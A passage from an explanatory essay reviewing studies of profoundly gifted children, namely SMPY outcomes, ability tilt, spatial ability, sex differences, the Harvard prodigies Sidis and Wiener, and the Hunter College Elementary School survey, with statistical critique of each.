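Some of this reflects how people wanted to live. The profoundly gifted men worked an average of 48 hours a week and the women 46, but the standard deviations were 11 and 16 hours. A woman one standard deviation above the average worked 62 hours, and one the same distance below it worked 30. Lubinski and Benbow argue that parents and teachers often expect more from such people than those people want for themselves. The satisfaction ratings fit this view. On seven-point scales, average ratings of jobs and careers were between 5.3 and 5.8, and ratings of life as a whole were between 5.0 and 5.3,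 about the same as for people in general. But these averages don't separate people who chose a quiet career from people who failed to get the career they wanted.

In a study of 677 SMPY participants from the wider top 1 per cent, only 12 per cent had achieved eminence by age fifty. The study's definition of eminence included full professorships at leading research universities. The rate for 605 of the elite graduate students was 20 per cent.

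### Does ability stop mattering above a threshold?

Many people believe that intelligence helps only up to a certain level, usually put at an IQ of 120 (Stewart-Williams, *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*). If this were true, a child in the top 1 in 10,000 would have no better prospects than one who only just reached the top 1 per cent, which begins at an IQ of about 135.

Lubinski and Benbow tested the claim with more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1 per cent. They divided the participants into quartiles by their combined mathematical and verbal SAT scores from about age thirteen. More than 25 years later, they compared how many in each quartile had earned a doctorate, published a scientific or technical article, published a literary work, obtained a patent, or reached the top 5 per cent of American incomes. They concluded that the top quartile had much better prospects than the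 bottom, though the bottom quartile still did far better than the general population.

They expressed the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If 40 per cent of one group earn doctorates and 25 per cent of another do, the odds are 0.67 and 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the extra ability made no difference.

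Judging from SMPY's other samples, about 27 per cent of the top 1 per cent would have doctorates if that group had the same mix of men and women as the 320. The odds of having a doctorate were about 2.1 times as high for the profoundly gifted, 44 per cent of whom had one, or about 3 times as high using the survey figure of 52 per cent. Either is a large difference between groups that should be equivalent under a threshold theory.

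As with Terman's men, a real difference between groups does little to help predict individual outcomes. In a group with equal numbers from the two levels, a person's level would explain 3 to 7 per cent of the variance in who earned a doctorate.

Lubinski and colleagues describe an earlier comparison among 1,975 people in the top 1 per cent in mathematics. By 33, the top quarter of this group had earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at top-fifty universities than the bottom quarter. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar differences remained after researchers accounted for level of education and university calibre, so better credentials don't fully explain the higher scorers' success.

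The evidence is strong against a threshold at 120, or anywhere near the start of the top 1 per cent. It is weaker on whether the benefits of ability shrink further up. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, as quoted in a 2014 post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, found that 4.1 per cent of SMPY's first two groups had tenure at a major research university about four decades after testing. By forty, the rates for the profoundly gifted were 7.5 per cent in SMPY and 4.3 per cent in the Duke sample, which put the Duke sample barely ahead of SMPY's first two groups, who were much less gifted. The profoundly gifted had had about ten fewer years to get tenure, so the eventual gap may be wider.

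### Schooling, family and prestige

No one followed a comparison group of children with the same schooling and family wealth but lower scores. Almost all of the profoundly gifted had moved through school faster than usual. According to a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's post, the writer Erik Hoel objects that SMPY was therefore not a purely observational study. Families also had to agree to enter their children for the SAT, so the sample may over-represent parents who knew about such programmes and cared about academic success. The quartile comparison reduces this problem because everyone in it came through a talent search, but children in the top quartile may still have had richer or better-educated parents.

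Family differences seem to have mattered even within the profoundly gifted group. About 30 per cent of its members had at least one parent born abroad, but among those who met the broad definition of high achievement at 33, the share was 41 per cent. This implies that about 59 per cent of the people with an immigrant parent met the definition, compared with about 36 per cent of the rest. The odds ratio is roughly 2.5, similar to that for being profoundly gifted rather than merely in the top 1 per cent. Immigrant parents may have been unusually well educated, or may have pushed their children towards medicine, which was one of the three ways to meet the definition.

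Tenure, a degree from a top-ten university and a job at a famous company are signs of prestige that are only loosely connected to a person's effect on the world. A research grant funds work that may or may not succeed. Universities also used the SAT to choose their students, and a child who did brilliantly on it at twelve was likely to do well on it again when applying. This could explain part of the link between the early score and later credentials. Patents and publications are less affected by this problem, but counting them gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one.

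Some job and income figures also look unreliable. Gelman, who was tested at eleven and belongs to SMPY's second group, was surprised to read that 15 per cent of that group were chief executives, and wondered whether this included people running their own small businesses. He also doubted that the top 1 per cent of incomes among the group's 249 married men began at only $400,000, given how many doctors and executives there were. But he recalls that children like him took the SAT in the 1970s without practising for it, so coaching is unlikely to explain their scores.

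The results are least certain for girls with exceptional mathematical ability. The 320 included 253 men and 67 women, and only 16 of the 185 people who were much stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning were women. Men and women earned doctorates at similar rates by age 33, but 17.8 per cent of the men had patents, compared with 4.3 per cent of the women. The gap was narrower among those who had qualified through mathematics, at 20.1 per cent of men and 9.1 per cent of women. Judging by the sample sizes, the 9.1 per cent was two women out of 22, and one more woman with a patent would have raised it to 14 per cent.

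## Predicting the field of achievement from tests at age thirteen

About half of the profoundly gifted earned doctorates, but parents could not predict from a twelve-year-old's giftedness alone whether the child would become an engineer or a historian. Terman thought that tests of general intelligence could not predict a person's field. The SAT is a little more useful because it produces two scores, and the gap between them helps somewhat to predict the field a child will choose.

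### Ability tilt

Psychologists call this gap ability tilt. Lubinski and colleagues used it to divide the 320 profoundly gifted people into three groups. "High-math" members had a mathematical score more than one standard deviation above their verbal score, "high-verbal" members had the reverse, and "high-flat" members had two scores within one standard deviation of each other. At 23, the groups had earned or planned to earn these degrees:

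| | High-math | High-flat | High-verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 169 and 16 | 53 and 9 | 31 and 42 |
| Average mathematical score | 729 | 719 | 556 |
| Average verbal score | 473 | 632 | 660 |
| First degree in mathematics or physical science | 69% | 58% | 29% |
| First degree in humanities or arts | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Graduate degree in mathematics or physical science | 34% | 32% | 8% |
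| Graduate degree in humanities or arts | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Physical science here includes engineering and computing. *Who Rises to the Top?* reports that 94 per cent of these people were in the top 1 per cent even on the lower of their two scores. Most could probably have done well in either kind of subject, but they tended towards the one that suited their greater strength.

The odds of taking a degree in mathematics or physical science were 5.4 times as high in the high-math group as in the high-verbal group. Some of that difference comes from sex, because the high-math group was nine-tenths male and the high-verbal group was mostly female. Among men, 72 per cent of the high-math group and 45 per cent of the high-verbal group took such degrees. Among women, 44 and 17 per cent did, though each figure represents only seven people. The odds ratio is about 3 for men and 4 for women, so tilt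 still matters within each sex, but high-math women were no more likely than high-verbal men to take these degrees.

### How far the groups overlap

A forecaster who knew nothing about tilt could guess "mathematics or physical science" for all 320 people and be right 58 per cent of the time. One who knew each person's tilt group would change the guess only for the high-verbal members, to "humanities or arts", and would be right 61 per cent of the time. The gain is larger when predicting only whether someone will take a degree in mathematics or physical science. Accuracy then rises from 58 per cent to about two-thirds, and tilt explains about 11 per cent of the variance, which is a good result by the standards of life-outcome prediction.

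Being strong in both mathematical and verbal ability, rather than mainly in mathematics, seems to have made people's field of study slightly harder to predict. This fits the idea that people with more talents have more options. The high-flat group was almost as good at mathematics as the high-math group but averaged about 160 points more on the verbal test. More of its members chose the humanities or arts, and fewer chose mathematics or physical science, although the second difference could be due to chance. Across five broad fields of study, the entropy, which is higher when choices are less predictable, was about 1.7 bits for the high-flat men and 1.5 for the high-math men.

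### Spatial ability

Neither part of the SAT directly tests spatial ability, which is skill at picturing objects and how they would look if turned or folded. In the late 1970s, SMPY gave spatial tests designed for high-school seniors to 563 thirteen-year-olds, whose SAT scores put them in the top half per cent. Researchers then looked for patents and scholarly publications when the participants were about 48. They found at least one for 160 people, whom Lubinski and Benbow divide into four groups:

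| Kind of product | People | Typical pattern of ability at thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 65 | High on all three abilities |
| Publication in biology or medicine | 35 | |
| Patent | 33 | Spatial ability stronger than verbal |
| Publication in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences | 27 | Verbal ability stronger than spatial |

The researchers used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that best separate the groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. Mathematical and verbal scores together accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variance between the four groups. The spatial score added another 7.5 per cent, for a total of 18. The original paper, Kell, Lubinski and colleagues' *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (2013), gives 10.8 and 7.6 per cent.

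A simpler case with two equally common fields illustrates what 18 per cent means. If a test score follows a bell curve in each field and explains 18 per cent of the variance between them, the two averages lie a little under one standard deviation apart. Guessing the field whose average is nearer to a person's score will then be right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the score explains 10.5 per cent, the guess will be right about 63 per cent of the time. The spatial test therefore adds about five correct guesses in a hundred.

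Guessing "science, technology, engineering or mathematics" for all 160 participants would be right 41 per cent of the time. The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest, because the researchers counted 32 people with both patents and publications only under their publications. Forecasting a thirteen-year-old's field is harder than the task in this analysis, which left out the 403 participants with neither a patent nor a publication. A forecaster would first have to predict whether the child would go on to produce either one, and the 18 per cent figure has no bearing on that.

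Two features of the study probably make the result look stronger than it is. The researchers chose the weights that best separated these 160 people, and such weights usually work less well for other people. They had also selected the children for high mathematical and verbal scores, which narrowed the range of those scores and weakened them as predictors more than it weakened spatial ability. In a less select group, spatial ability might add proportionally less to a forecast based on the SAT.

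Spatial ability at age thirteen clearly distinguished future inventors from future humanities scholars 35 years in advance. This supports Warne and colleagues' view that predicting eminence requires tests of several abilities. It also means that talent searches that use only the SAT can overlook children with strong spatial reasoning. In Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013), Lubinski said such students have "exceptional and under-challenged potential", especially for engineering and technology.

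### Adding values to abilities

People choose fields partly by their interests and values, which ability tests don't measure. Questionnaires can measure them even in early adolescence. Lubinski and Benbow report that gifted thirteen-year-olds' answers to questionnaires designed for older people agreed well with their answers to the same questionnaires 15 to 20 years later.

Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, combined values with abilities to forecast careers at fifty. The method has four steps:

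1. At about thirteen, the children took the SAT and the Study of Values, a questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about six things, including the discovery of truth, beauty, practical usefulness and helping others. The six scores always add up to 240, so a child can score higher on one value only by scoring lower on others.
2. When the children had grown up and finished college, researchers sorted their degrees into science and technology, humanities, and everything else. They then calculated the weights on the earlier scores that best separated these three groups. This gave each person a mathematical-scientific score and a verbal-humanistic score.
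3. The researchers kept the weights fixed. The same two scores also helped to separate people's occupations at 33.
4. At fifty, Bernstein and colleagues identified the people who had become eminent and compared the average scores of those eminent in science and technology, in the humanities and social sciences, and in other fields.

This is a better test than the spatial study because the weights were fixed, so nobody could adjust them to fit the careers they were supposed to predict. Bernstein and colleagues applied the method to the 677 SMPY participants, 12 per cent of whom had become eminent by fifty. The eminent included full professors, executives of the largest American companies, distinguished judges and lawyers, leaders in biomedicine, and award-winning writers and journalists. The two scores distinguished the three kinds of eminence. The researchers then applied the same weights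 to similar tests that the 605 elite graduate students had taken at about 25. A fifth of these students had become eminent in science or technology by fifty, and on average they had higher mathematical-scientific scores than the others.

The method is better at predicting the field in which someone might become eminent than at predicting who will become eminent. Its weights came from people's choice of degree, which indicates their field but not how much they will achieve in it. Even if some pattern of scores doubled a child's chance of eminence, from 12 to 24 per cent, the best guess would still be that the child would not become eminent. The two scores are more useful for predicting, for example, that if a particular girl becomes eminent, it will more likely be in law or literature than in physics.

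### What set science leaders apart

The graduate students are also useful for studying what matters among people who already have the ability and have chosen the field. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) followed the full group of 714 first- and second-year students, nearly half of them women. Twenty-five years after SMPY recruited the students, the researchers searched public records for leaders in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("STEM leaders"). To qualify, someone usually needed tenure at a research-intensive university, a senior post in government or a very large company, at least 20 patents, at least 75 publications, or at least $2.75 million in federal research grants.

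The researchers classed 152 people, or 21 per cent of the group, as leaders. Early awards, grade-skipping and other advantages at school did not clearly distinguish the leaders from the rest. Nor did scores on the Graduate Record Examination, the American test for entry to graduate school, but this is not evidence that ability had stopped mattering, because the test was far too easy for these students. They averaged 742 out of 800 on its quantitative part, and about three in ten of the men had the top score.

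Leaders differed most clearly from others in how long they worked. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked an average of 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4. Female leaders worked 51.9 hours and other women 46.0. If hours follow bell curves, these figures imply that a man who worked 60 hours a week had about a 39 per cent chance of being a leader at fifty, compared with 16 per cent for a man who worked 45.

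The hours people worked at 35 were also measured late, when some already had demanding university posts, so the long hours may partly have resulted from early success. McCabe and colleagues' measurements at 25 are fairer evidence, and they showed smaller differences. Future female leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study, against 51 for other women. Future male leaders did not study significantly longer than other men, but they spent about four hours less on leisure. They also scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on scientific interests, a difference that by itself explains about 2 per cent of the variance in which men became leaders. In both sexes, future leaders described themselves as more self-confident and dominant, and as less in need of sympathy.

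McCabe and colleagues tested so many traits that some of these differences are probably flukes. Their questionnaires covered nearly 130 scales and preferences. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce differences between leaders and others on six or seven of these in each sex. The researchers acknowledge this and ask readers to look for patterns rather than rely on any single comparison. The pattern of hard work, confidence and narrow scientific focus is plausible, and it fits the greater perseverance and ambition that Terman found in his most successful men.

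The definition of a leader also combines how much people achieved with whether they stayed in science. People who left science and became leaders elsewhere counted as nonleaders, as did those who stayed and had good but not outstanding careers. Strong scientific interests could therefore predict leadership by predicting who would remain in science. McCabe and colleagues conclude that data from the mid-twenties can predict who will become a STEM leader. The data do distinguish leaders from nonleaders as groups, but most of the differences are too small to predict much about an individual student.

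### Men and women at fifty

Much of the remaining difference between equally able people comes from how they want to spend their time, and this is clearest in comparisons of men and women. In 2017 and 2018, SMPY's researchers surveyed 263 men and 71 women from the profoundly gifted group, nearly seven in ten of its original members, at about age fifty.

| At about fifty | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
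| Doctorate | 51% | 60% |
| Held a high-impact post | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Any scholarly publication | 43% | 51% |
| Publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 28% | 8% |
| Publication in biology or medicine | 7% | 21% |
| Patent | 19% | 6% |
| Worked full-time | 83% | 69% |
| Median income | $170,000 | $101,000 |

High-impact posts included tenure at a research-intensive university, senior government jobs and leading positions in law, medicine or business. Men and women reached them at almost the same rate, although with only 71 women the study could have missed a true gap of ten percentage points. Their fields were very different, and knowing a member's sex would have helped considerably in predicting whether any scientific papers they wrote would be in physics or biology.

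Tilt and interests probably account for some of this. The women in the group had broader interests than the men, and most of the women had verbal scores well above their mathematical ones. Among the elite science graduate students, men and women began with similar abilities and interests, and the large difference in field was almost absent. By fifty, 76 per cent of the men who answered the survey and 73 per cent of the women had published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

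Men and women still differed in working time. Among the former graduate students, 94 per cent of the men worked full-time, compared with 76 per cent of the women. Over the previous fifteen years, the men had averaged about 50 hours a week on their careers and 40 on family and home, while the women had averaged 44 and 52. The profoundly gifted showed the same pattern, with men averaging 48 hours on their careers and 34 on family and home, and women 44 and 41. In both groups, a quarter of the women said they would not work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men.

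Whether these choices led to a gap in achievement between men and women depends on the measure. McCabe and colleagues' definition of leaders gave weight to large numbers of papers, patents and grants, and 26 per cent of the male graduate students and 16 per cent of the female ones met it. Among those who answered the survey, 20 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women held high-impact posts. Long hours may matter more for producing 75 papers than for reaching a senior position.

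Men and women were about equally satisfied with their careers, relationships and lives, and both scored well above average on several measures of wellbeing. When asked what made life worth living, 68 per cent of the profoundly gifted men and 75 per cent of the women mentioned family, while 18 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women mentioned work. The men more often said they cared about high earnings, taking risks and being the best in their field, while the women more often said they cared about part-time work and time for close relationships.

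We cannot tell from these answers how freely people chose. Someone who has spent fifteen years doing most of the childcare may come to value part-time work because of it. The graduate students' answers at 25 are more informative, since most of their careers still lay ahead. The women already rated being able to work part-time for a while as more important than the men did, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Their later lives are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the preference, but many of the women may already have expected to do more of the work at home. At 35, 64 per cent of the male leaders had children, compared with 48 per cent of the female leaders.

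## Harvard's child students of 1909 and Hunter College Elementary School

Popular arguments about prodigies rely less on SMPY than on two smaller groups, which seem to contradict each other about how predictable the lives of the very gifted are. Of the few boys who studied at Harvard as children around 1909, one became a great mathematician and another a reclusive clerk. The pupils of Hunter College Elementary School, a selective public school in New York, mostly became comfortable professionals. Much of the contrast comes from how people came to hear about each group.

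### Four boys at Harvard

| | Arrived at Harvard | Later life |
|---|---|---|
| William James Sidis | 1909, aged 11 | Routine office jobs; wrote mostly under pseudonyms |
| Norbert Wiener | 1909, aged 14, as a graduate student | Mathematician; founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines |
| Adolf Berle | 1909, aged 14 | Lawyer, adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, diplomat |
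| Roger Sessions | 1911, aged 14 | Composer who won a Pulitzer Prize |

Newspapers wrote about Sidis and Wiener in 1909. In *Harvard's New Boy Wonders Not the First at That Institution*, Watkins (1909) wrote that Sidis had typed expertly at four, qualified as an accountant before he was five and invented a new system of logarithms at ten. Watkins also promised stories of famous children who did not "flatten out", reassuring readers about prodigies by picking earlier ones who had succeeded.

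Sidis's father, Boris, was a psychologist who believed that a child whose education began at two could know as much as a college graduate by ten. He named his son after his friend William James, the philosopher, who thought people have reserves of mental energy they rarely use. The American Magazine (1910) used James's theory to introduce the boy's upbringing, and Boris urged other parents to copy his methods. Harvard refused to admit Sidis at nine because of his age and made him wait two years.

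Early in 1910 Sidis lectured on four-dimensional bodies to about a hundred professors and advanced students. Daniel Comstock, a physicist at MIT, afterwards assured reporters that the boy would become one of the great mathematicians of the age, according to American Heritage's *William James Sidis* (1979). Wiener, who knew Sidis, judged more cautiously in *Ex-Prodigy* (1953) that someone in the early years of a graduate degree could have been proud of such a talk. That is remarkable for an eleven-year-old, but Wiener was judging how early Sidis had learned existing mathematics, not whether he would discover any.

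Wiener was then struggling. He had graduated from Tufts College at fourteen and gone to Harvard to study zoology, but the laboratory work did not suit him, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Norbert Wiener* (2024). His autobiography titles the chapter on that year "The Square Peg". He then moved to Cornell on a scholarship in philosophy, and a year later he returned to Harvard, still in philosophy. Anyone who judged the two boys by Comstock's lecture hall and Wiener's laboratory work would have wrongly predicted which one would become a great mathematician.

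Sidis graduated with honours at sixteen, with a mixture of As, Bs and Cs, and told reporters that the only way to live the perfect life was in seclusion. After a group of Harvard students threatened him physically, his parents found him a post at the Rice Institute in Houston, where at seventeen he taught mathematics to students older than himself. He lasted less than a year there, then spent two and a half years at Harvard Law School and left without a degree. In 1919 police arrested him at a socialist May Day parade in Boston that had turned violent, and a judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. His father arranged with the prosecutor to keep him out of jail, but his parents held him for a year in their sanatorium and threatened to send him to an asylum.

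From 1921 he supported himself by operating adding machines and doing similar work, and he became estranged from his parents. The New Yorker described him in 1937 as a lonely man in a shabby room, and he sued. The courts rejected his invasion-of-privacy claim, but the magazine paid $3,000 to settle his libel claim. He died of a brain haemorrhage in 1944, aged 46.

Time's *Prodigious Failure* calls Sidis a failure in its headline. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Child Prodigies Who Became 20th Century Celebrities* leaves open whether he was a pathetic recluse or a man who succeeded in living on his own terms. Sidis's own statement at sixteen predicted his adult life better than Comstock's did, because it was about what he wanted rather than what he could do. But he did not simply get his wish, since he had not chosen the arrest, the sanatorium or the publicity, and they may have made seclusion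 more attractive.

### Legends about Sidis

Nobody has produced a record of the test behind the widely repeated claim that Sidis had an IQ between 250 and 300. His sister Helena told the author Abraham Sperling that a psychologist had tested her brother a few years before his death, and Sperling printed the story in 1946. Sidis took a civil service examination in New York in 1933, and he wrote in a letter that his place on the list, 254th, was "not so encouraging". Helena may have turned that ranking into an IQ.

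An IQ of 250 makes little sense in any case. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16, it is 9.4 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 100 billion billion would score that high, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. The older method of dividing mental age by actual age doesn't make the number more sensible, because a forty-year-old with an IQ of 250 would need a mental age of 100.

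Other stories about him are exaggerated or come only from his family. Helena said that he knew all the languages in the world, and his mother said that he could learn one in a day. A University of Houston essay says he gave his Harvard talk at nine, but he was eleven. It also suggests that he may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived, though no one tested him in a way that could support such a ranking.

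Sidis also continued to produce work after college. He published a book on cosmology and the origin of life in 1925, patented a perpetual calendar, and wrote a long manuscript on Native Americans' contribution to American democracy. The book described regions of space where the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase, runs backwards. The inventor Buckminster Fuller thought it predicted black holes, but a black hole is a region whose gravity is too strong for light to escape. Hardly anyone read the book at the time. On the checklist SMPY's researchers used, Sidis would still have counted among the minority with at least one patent and the very small minority with at least one book.

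### The Hunter survey

According to the description of *Genius Revisited*, Hunter College set up its elementary school in the early 1940s for children with IQs at least two standard deviations above average. The book, which Rena Subotnik, Lee Kassan, Ellen Summers and Alan Wasser published in 1993, reports on a 1988 survey of former pupils. Hunter College's president had given Subotnik $5,000 to find out whether Terman's results would hold for another group, so the questionnaire followed the one Terman's team had given its subjects in midlife.

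The school took about 50 children a year, most aged four or five. Subotnik and her colleagues studied the classes of 1948 to 1960, when admission depended heavily on IQ. Those classes had about 600 graduates. Childhood IQ scores in the group studied averaged 157 and ranged from 122 to 196. The graduates were hard to find because the school had kept only their parents' addresses. The researchers checked these addresses in the Manhattan telephone directory and found that many of the parents had not moved. In all, 210 graduates, or 35 per cent, returned the questionnaire.

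Their careers were conventional and successful. More than 80 per cent had at least a master's degree, and 68 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had a PhD or a degree in law or medicine. About 20 per cent of the men were lawyers, 18 per cent were doctors and 16 per cent were professors. Just over half of the women were teachers, writers or psychologists, and only two described themselves as mainly homemakers. The men's median income was $75,000, worth about $226,000 today, and the women's was $40,000. Among college teachers and psychologists, the men still earned more, at $50,000 to the women's $30,000.

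The low response rate makes these percentages less reliable than SMPY's, but it cannot alone explain why they are so high. Even if none of the 390 people who did not reply had a master's degree, the rate for all 600 would be about 28 per cent. In *Genius Revisited Revisited*, the writer Gwern puts the rate for Americans of their generation below 7 per cent.

Subotnik and colleagues had compared the Hunter group with Terman's subjects in a 1989 article. In both groups, healthy, sociable children had become successful adults who were fairly content with their lives. The main difference was in the women's careers. Only 4 per cent of Terman's women had doctorates, a tenth of the Hunter women's rate for comparable degrees. Among the men, the rates were 68 per cent for Hunter and 27 per cent for Terman. But the Hunter men reached adulthood when far more Americans were going to graduate school,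 and people with good degrees may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire.

### Disappointment and its explanations

Subotnik and her colleagues found plenty of physicians, lawyers and professors, but were disappointed to find "no superstars" and only one or two familiar names. In the book's foreword, James Gallagher, a specialist in gifted education, regretted the lack of "creative rebels" who might revolutionise a field.

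One explanation they considered was the school's aims. Hunter had played down grades and competition and offered a broad curriculum, which may have left pupils with many interests and no consuming one. The graduates might also have weighed the demands of world-class achievement and decided that a happy, successful life was the more intelligent choice. Many, especially the women, said they had deliberately avoided the most demanding careers.

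This is plausible and fits the differences in working hours and priorities that SMPY found, but the survey cannot show that the school caused it. Former pupils split about evenly between those who thought the school was too competitive and those who thought it wasn't competitive enough. The researchers also had no comparison group, such as children who had narrowly missed a place, so they could not tell whether the school had dampened its pupils' ambitions or whether the same children would have become doctors and lawyers anyway.

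Gallagher's foreword offered a darker theory, that the Hunter graduates may have lacked a "psychological worm" to push them. Norbert Wiener had a domineering father and an unhappy youth, and Gallagher wondered whether he would have had the drive to create cybernetics if his family had been warm and agreeable. But Sidis also had an ambitious father, was miserable at Harvard and quarreled bitterly with his parents, and he used his freedom to collect streetcar transfers. Unhappiness might raise the chance of both outcomes, but Gallagher's example gives no reason to think that a harsher school would have produced more people like Wiener than like Sidis.

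### How many eminent graduates should Hunter have had?

Gwern argues that the missing superstars need no explanation, because 600 children are too few. About one American in a million has won a Nobel Prize in science. For the school to expect a single laureate, its pupils would have needed more than 1,600 times the usual chance, and it would still have had none more than a third of the time:

| Each pupil's chance of a Nobel | Expected laureates among 600 | Chance of no laureates |
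|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000, as for Americans generally | 0.0006 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,600, the earlier rough estimate for a child who passed Terman's test | 0.23 | 79% |
| 1 in 600 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 200 | 3 | 5% |

The argument is convincing for Nobel Prizes but weaker for lesser distinctions. If eminence is defined so that one very bright child in a hundred attains it, 600 pupils should include about six eminent people, and the chance of finding none is only 0.2 per cent. SMPY used a looser definition and found that 12 per cent of its participants were eminent at fifty. At that rate, Hunter's 210 respondents would include about 25 eminent people. Subotnik and her colleagues did not count how many met that definition, so nobody knows whether Hunter's graduates fell short of SMPY's participants. The two studies reached different conclusions partly because Subotnik's team hoped to find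 revolutionaries, a higher standard than the distinguished careers SMPY looked for.

The claim that Hunter produced no one of note may not be true. Lists of its alumni include Ron Brown, who became US commerce secretary, and Jonathan Tunick, a Broadway orchestrator who has won an Oscar, an Emmy, a Grammy and a Tony. Judging by their ages, both would have left the school during the years surveyed. The lists also include David Politzer, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for explaining how the force that binds quarks behaves. The Nobel Prize's *H. David Politzer* gives his birth date as August 1949, so he would normally have finished sixth grade in 1961, one year after the last class in the study. These lists are poorly documented, and the men may have attended only briefly. If the lists are right, extending the study by one year would have raised the number of laureates from none to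 one and made Hunter's rate look extraordinary instead of disappointing. Brown's cabinet post and Politzer's prize also came after 1988, so the researchers could not have known about either.

### Testing at five

Gwern's second objection matters more for judging what high intelligence does to a life. An exceptional score is partly real ability and partly luck, early development or a good day, so people chosen for their high scores usually score lower when tested again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The average adult IQ to expect from the Hunter children is

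expected adult IQ = m + r × (157 − m)

where m is the average of the population they came from and r is the correlation between childhood and adult scores. For tests at age five, Gwern puts r at 0.5 to 0.6. With r at 0.5 and m at 100, the expected adult average is about 128. Gwern thinks that the families who used the school had a higher average, about 110, which raises the answer to 133. Either way, the typical Hunter graduate was probably in the top 2 or 3 per cent of adults and not near the top 1 in 10,000. On Gwern's figures, only about 32 of the 600 would still have been above 157.

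The correlation of 0.5 is an estimate, which Subotnik's team could have checked because the school tested its pupils repeatedly. Other evidence also suggests early scores are unstable. David Lohman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, calculated that only about a quarter of four-year-olds who score 130 or more would do so again at seventeen.

Gwern adds a comparison with Hunter College High School, which chose most of its pupils by an examination at about eleven. It had 96 alumni with Wikipedia entries, against about five for the elementary school. Adjusted for the schools' sizes, that is roughly eight times the elementary school's rate, and by Gwern's formula the high school should also have about eight times as many graduates who remained above 157 as adults. This match is less impressive than it looks, because Gwern had no average IQ for the high school and assumed both that it was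 also 157 and that scores at eleven and in adulthood had a very high correlation of 0.95. Biographies also mention people's high schools more often than their elementary schools, and longer lists of the elementary school's alumni have since appeared. Even so, a test at eleven or twelve identifies exceptional adults much better than a test at five. The Hunter survey is therefore poor evidence about the profoundly gifted, and it does not contradict the high rates of achievement among the children SMPY tested at twelve.

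### Scattered lives and similar ones

The four Harvard boys became a mathematician, a lawyer, a composer and a clerk, which is about as much variety as one would expect from four men picked at random from the supposedly uniform Hunter group. A fifth of the Hunter men worked in law, slightly fewer in medicine, 16 per cent in university teaching and the rest in various other jobs. The chance that four of them would all have different occupations was therefore roughly 40 to 55 per cent, depending on how varied the other jobs were. A description of four people naturally emphasises their differences more than percentages from a survey of 210 do.

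The Hunter graduates also varied more than the summary suggests. Whether one of the women would earn a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine was nearly as uncertain as a coin toss (0.97 bits of entropy), and the men's incomes ranged up to $500,000. The graduates' general level of achievement appeared predictable from the survey, but individual outcomes remained quite uncertain.

Three of the four Harvard boys became nationally known, which is harder to match, but nobody drew up the list in advance. The University of Houston essay places Sessions among the prodigies of 1909, though he was twelve that year and had not yet started at Harvard. It probably included him because he became a well-known composer. A boy who entered Harvard at fourteen and became a country solicitor would have been less likely to be remembered.

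A fairer test would use only the two boys whom newspapers singled out at the time. One became one of the century's leading mathematicians and the other gave up mathematics. A sample of two is so small that this result is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

Sidis and Wiener both came from immigrant or academic homes and had fathers who took charge of their education, and reporters often treated them as products of the same method. Hulbert, in an excerpt from *Off the Charts*, objects that their upbringings and temperaments differed sharply. Wiener was also three years older when he reached Harvard and had already spent three years at a high school in the small town of Ayer. *Concise Encyclopedia of Tufts History* (Sauer, Branco and colleagues, 2000) records that he had a Tufts degree as well. Sidis attracted far more publicity and later had the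 bad luck to be arrested when judges were punishing radicals severely. Any of these differences might help explain why their lives turned out differently, but a comparison of two people cannot separate their effects.

Researchers would have had trouble reaching someone like Sidis through the Hunter survey. He avoided publicity, changed jobs and used several names. The school would have had only his parents' address, and he had broken with them. If one Hunter pupil in a hundred had lived like that, there would have been about six among the 600, and most of them would probably have been among the 390 who never replied. If the Harvard boys had received the same questionnaire in middle age, a professor, a lawyer and a music teacher would probably have replied, and Sidis would not.

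## What schools did with exceptionally able children, and what followed

Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, spent more than twenty years looking for children with IQs above 180 and found twelve. Her book about them, *Children Above 180 IQ*, came out in 1942, three years after her death. Many of the twelve were lonely. They liked complicated games with strict rules, which children their own age could not follow, and older children did not want a small child tagging along. Hollingworth thought a child with an IQ of 140 wasted half the day in an ordinary classroom, and a child above 170 nearly all of it.

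Hollingworth concluded that the easiest IQ to grow up with was between about 125 and 155, because children in that range were bright enough to lead others and close enough to them to be understood. Arithmetic gives this some support. On the old mental-age scale, an eight-year-old with an IQ of 140 thinks like a typical eleven-year-old, while one with an IQ of 180 thinks like a fourteen-year-old. A primary school of 500 pupils will have about five in the top 1 per cent, so they can find one another. In a school of that size, a child in the top 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1 in 20 chance of having a schoolmate at the same level. The Davidson Institute's *Tips for Parents* reports that Terman's subjects above IQ 170 were often solitary too. But Hollingworth did not search for her subjects systematically, and a lonely prodigy may be more likely than a cheerful one to come to a psychologist's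 attention.

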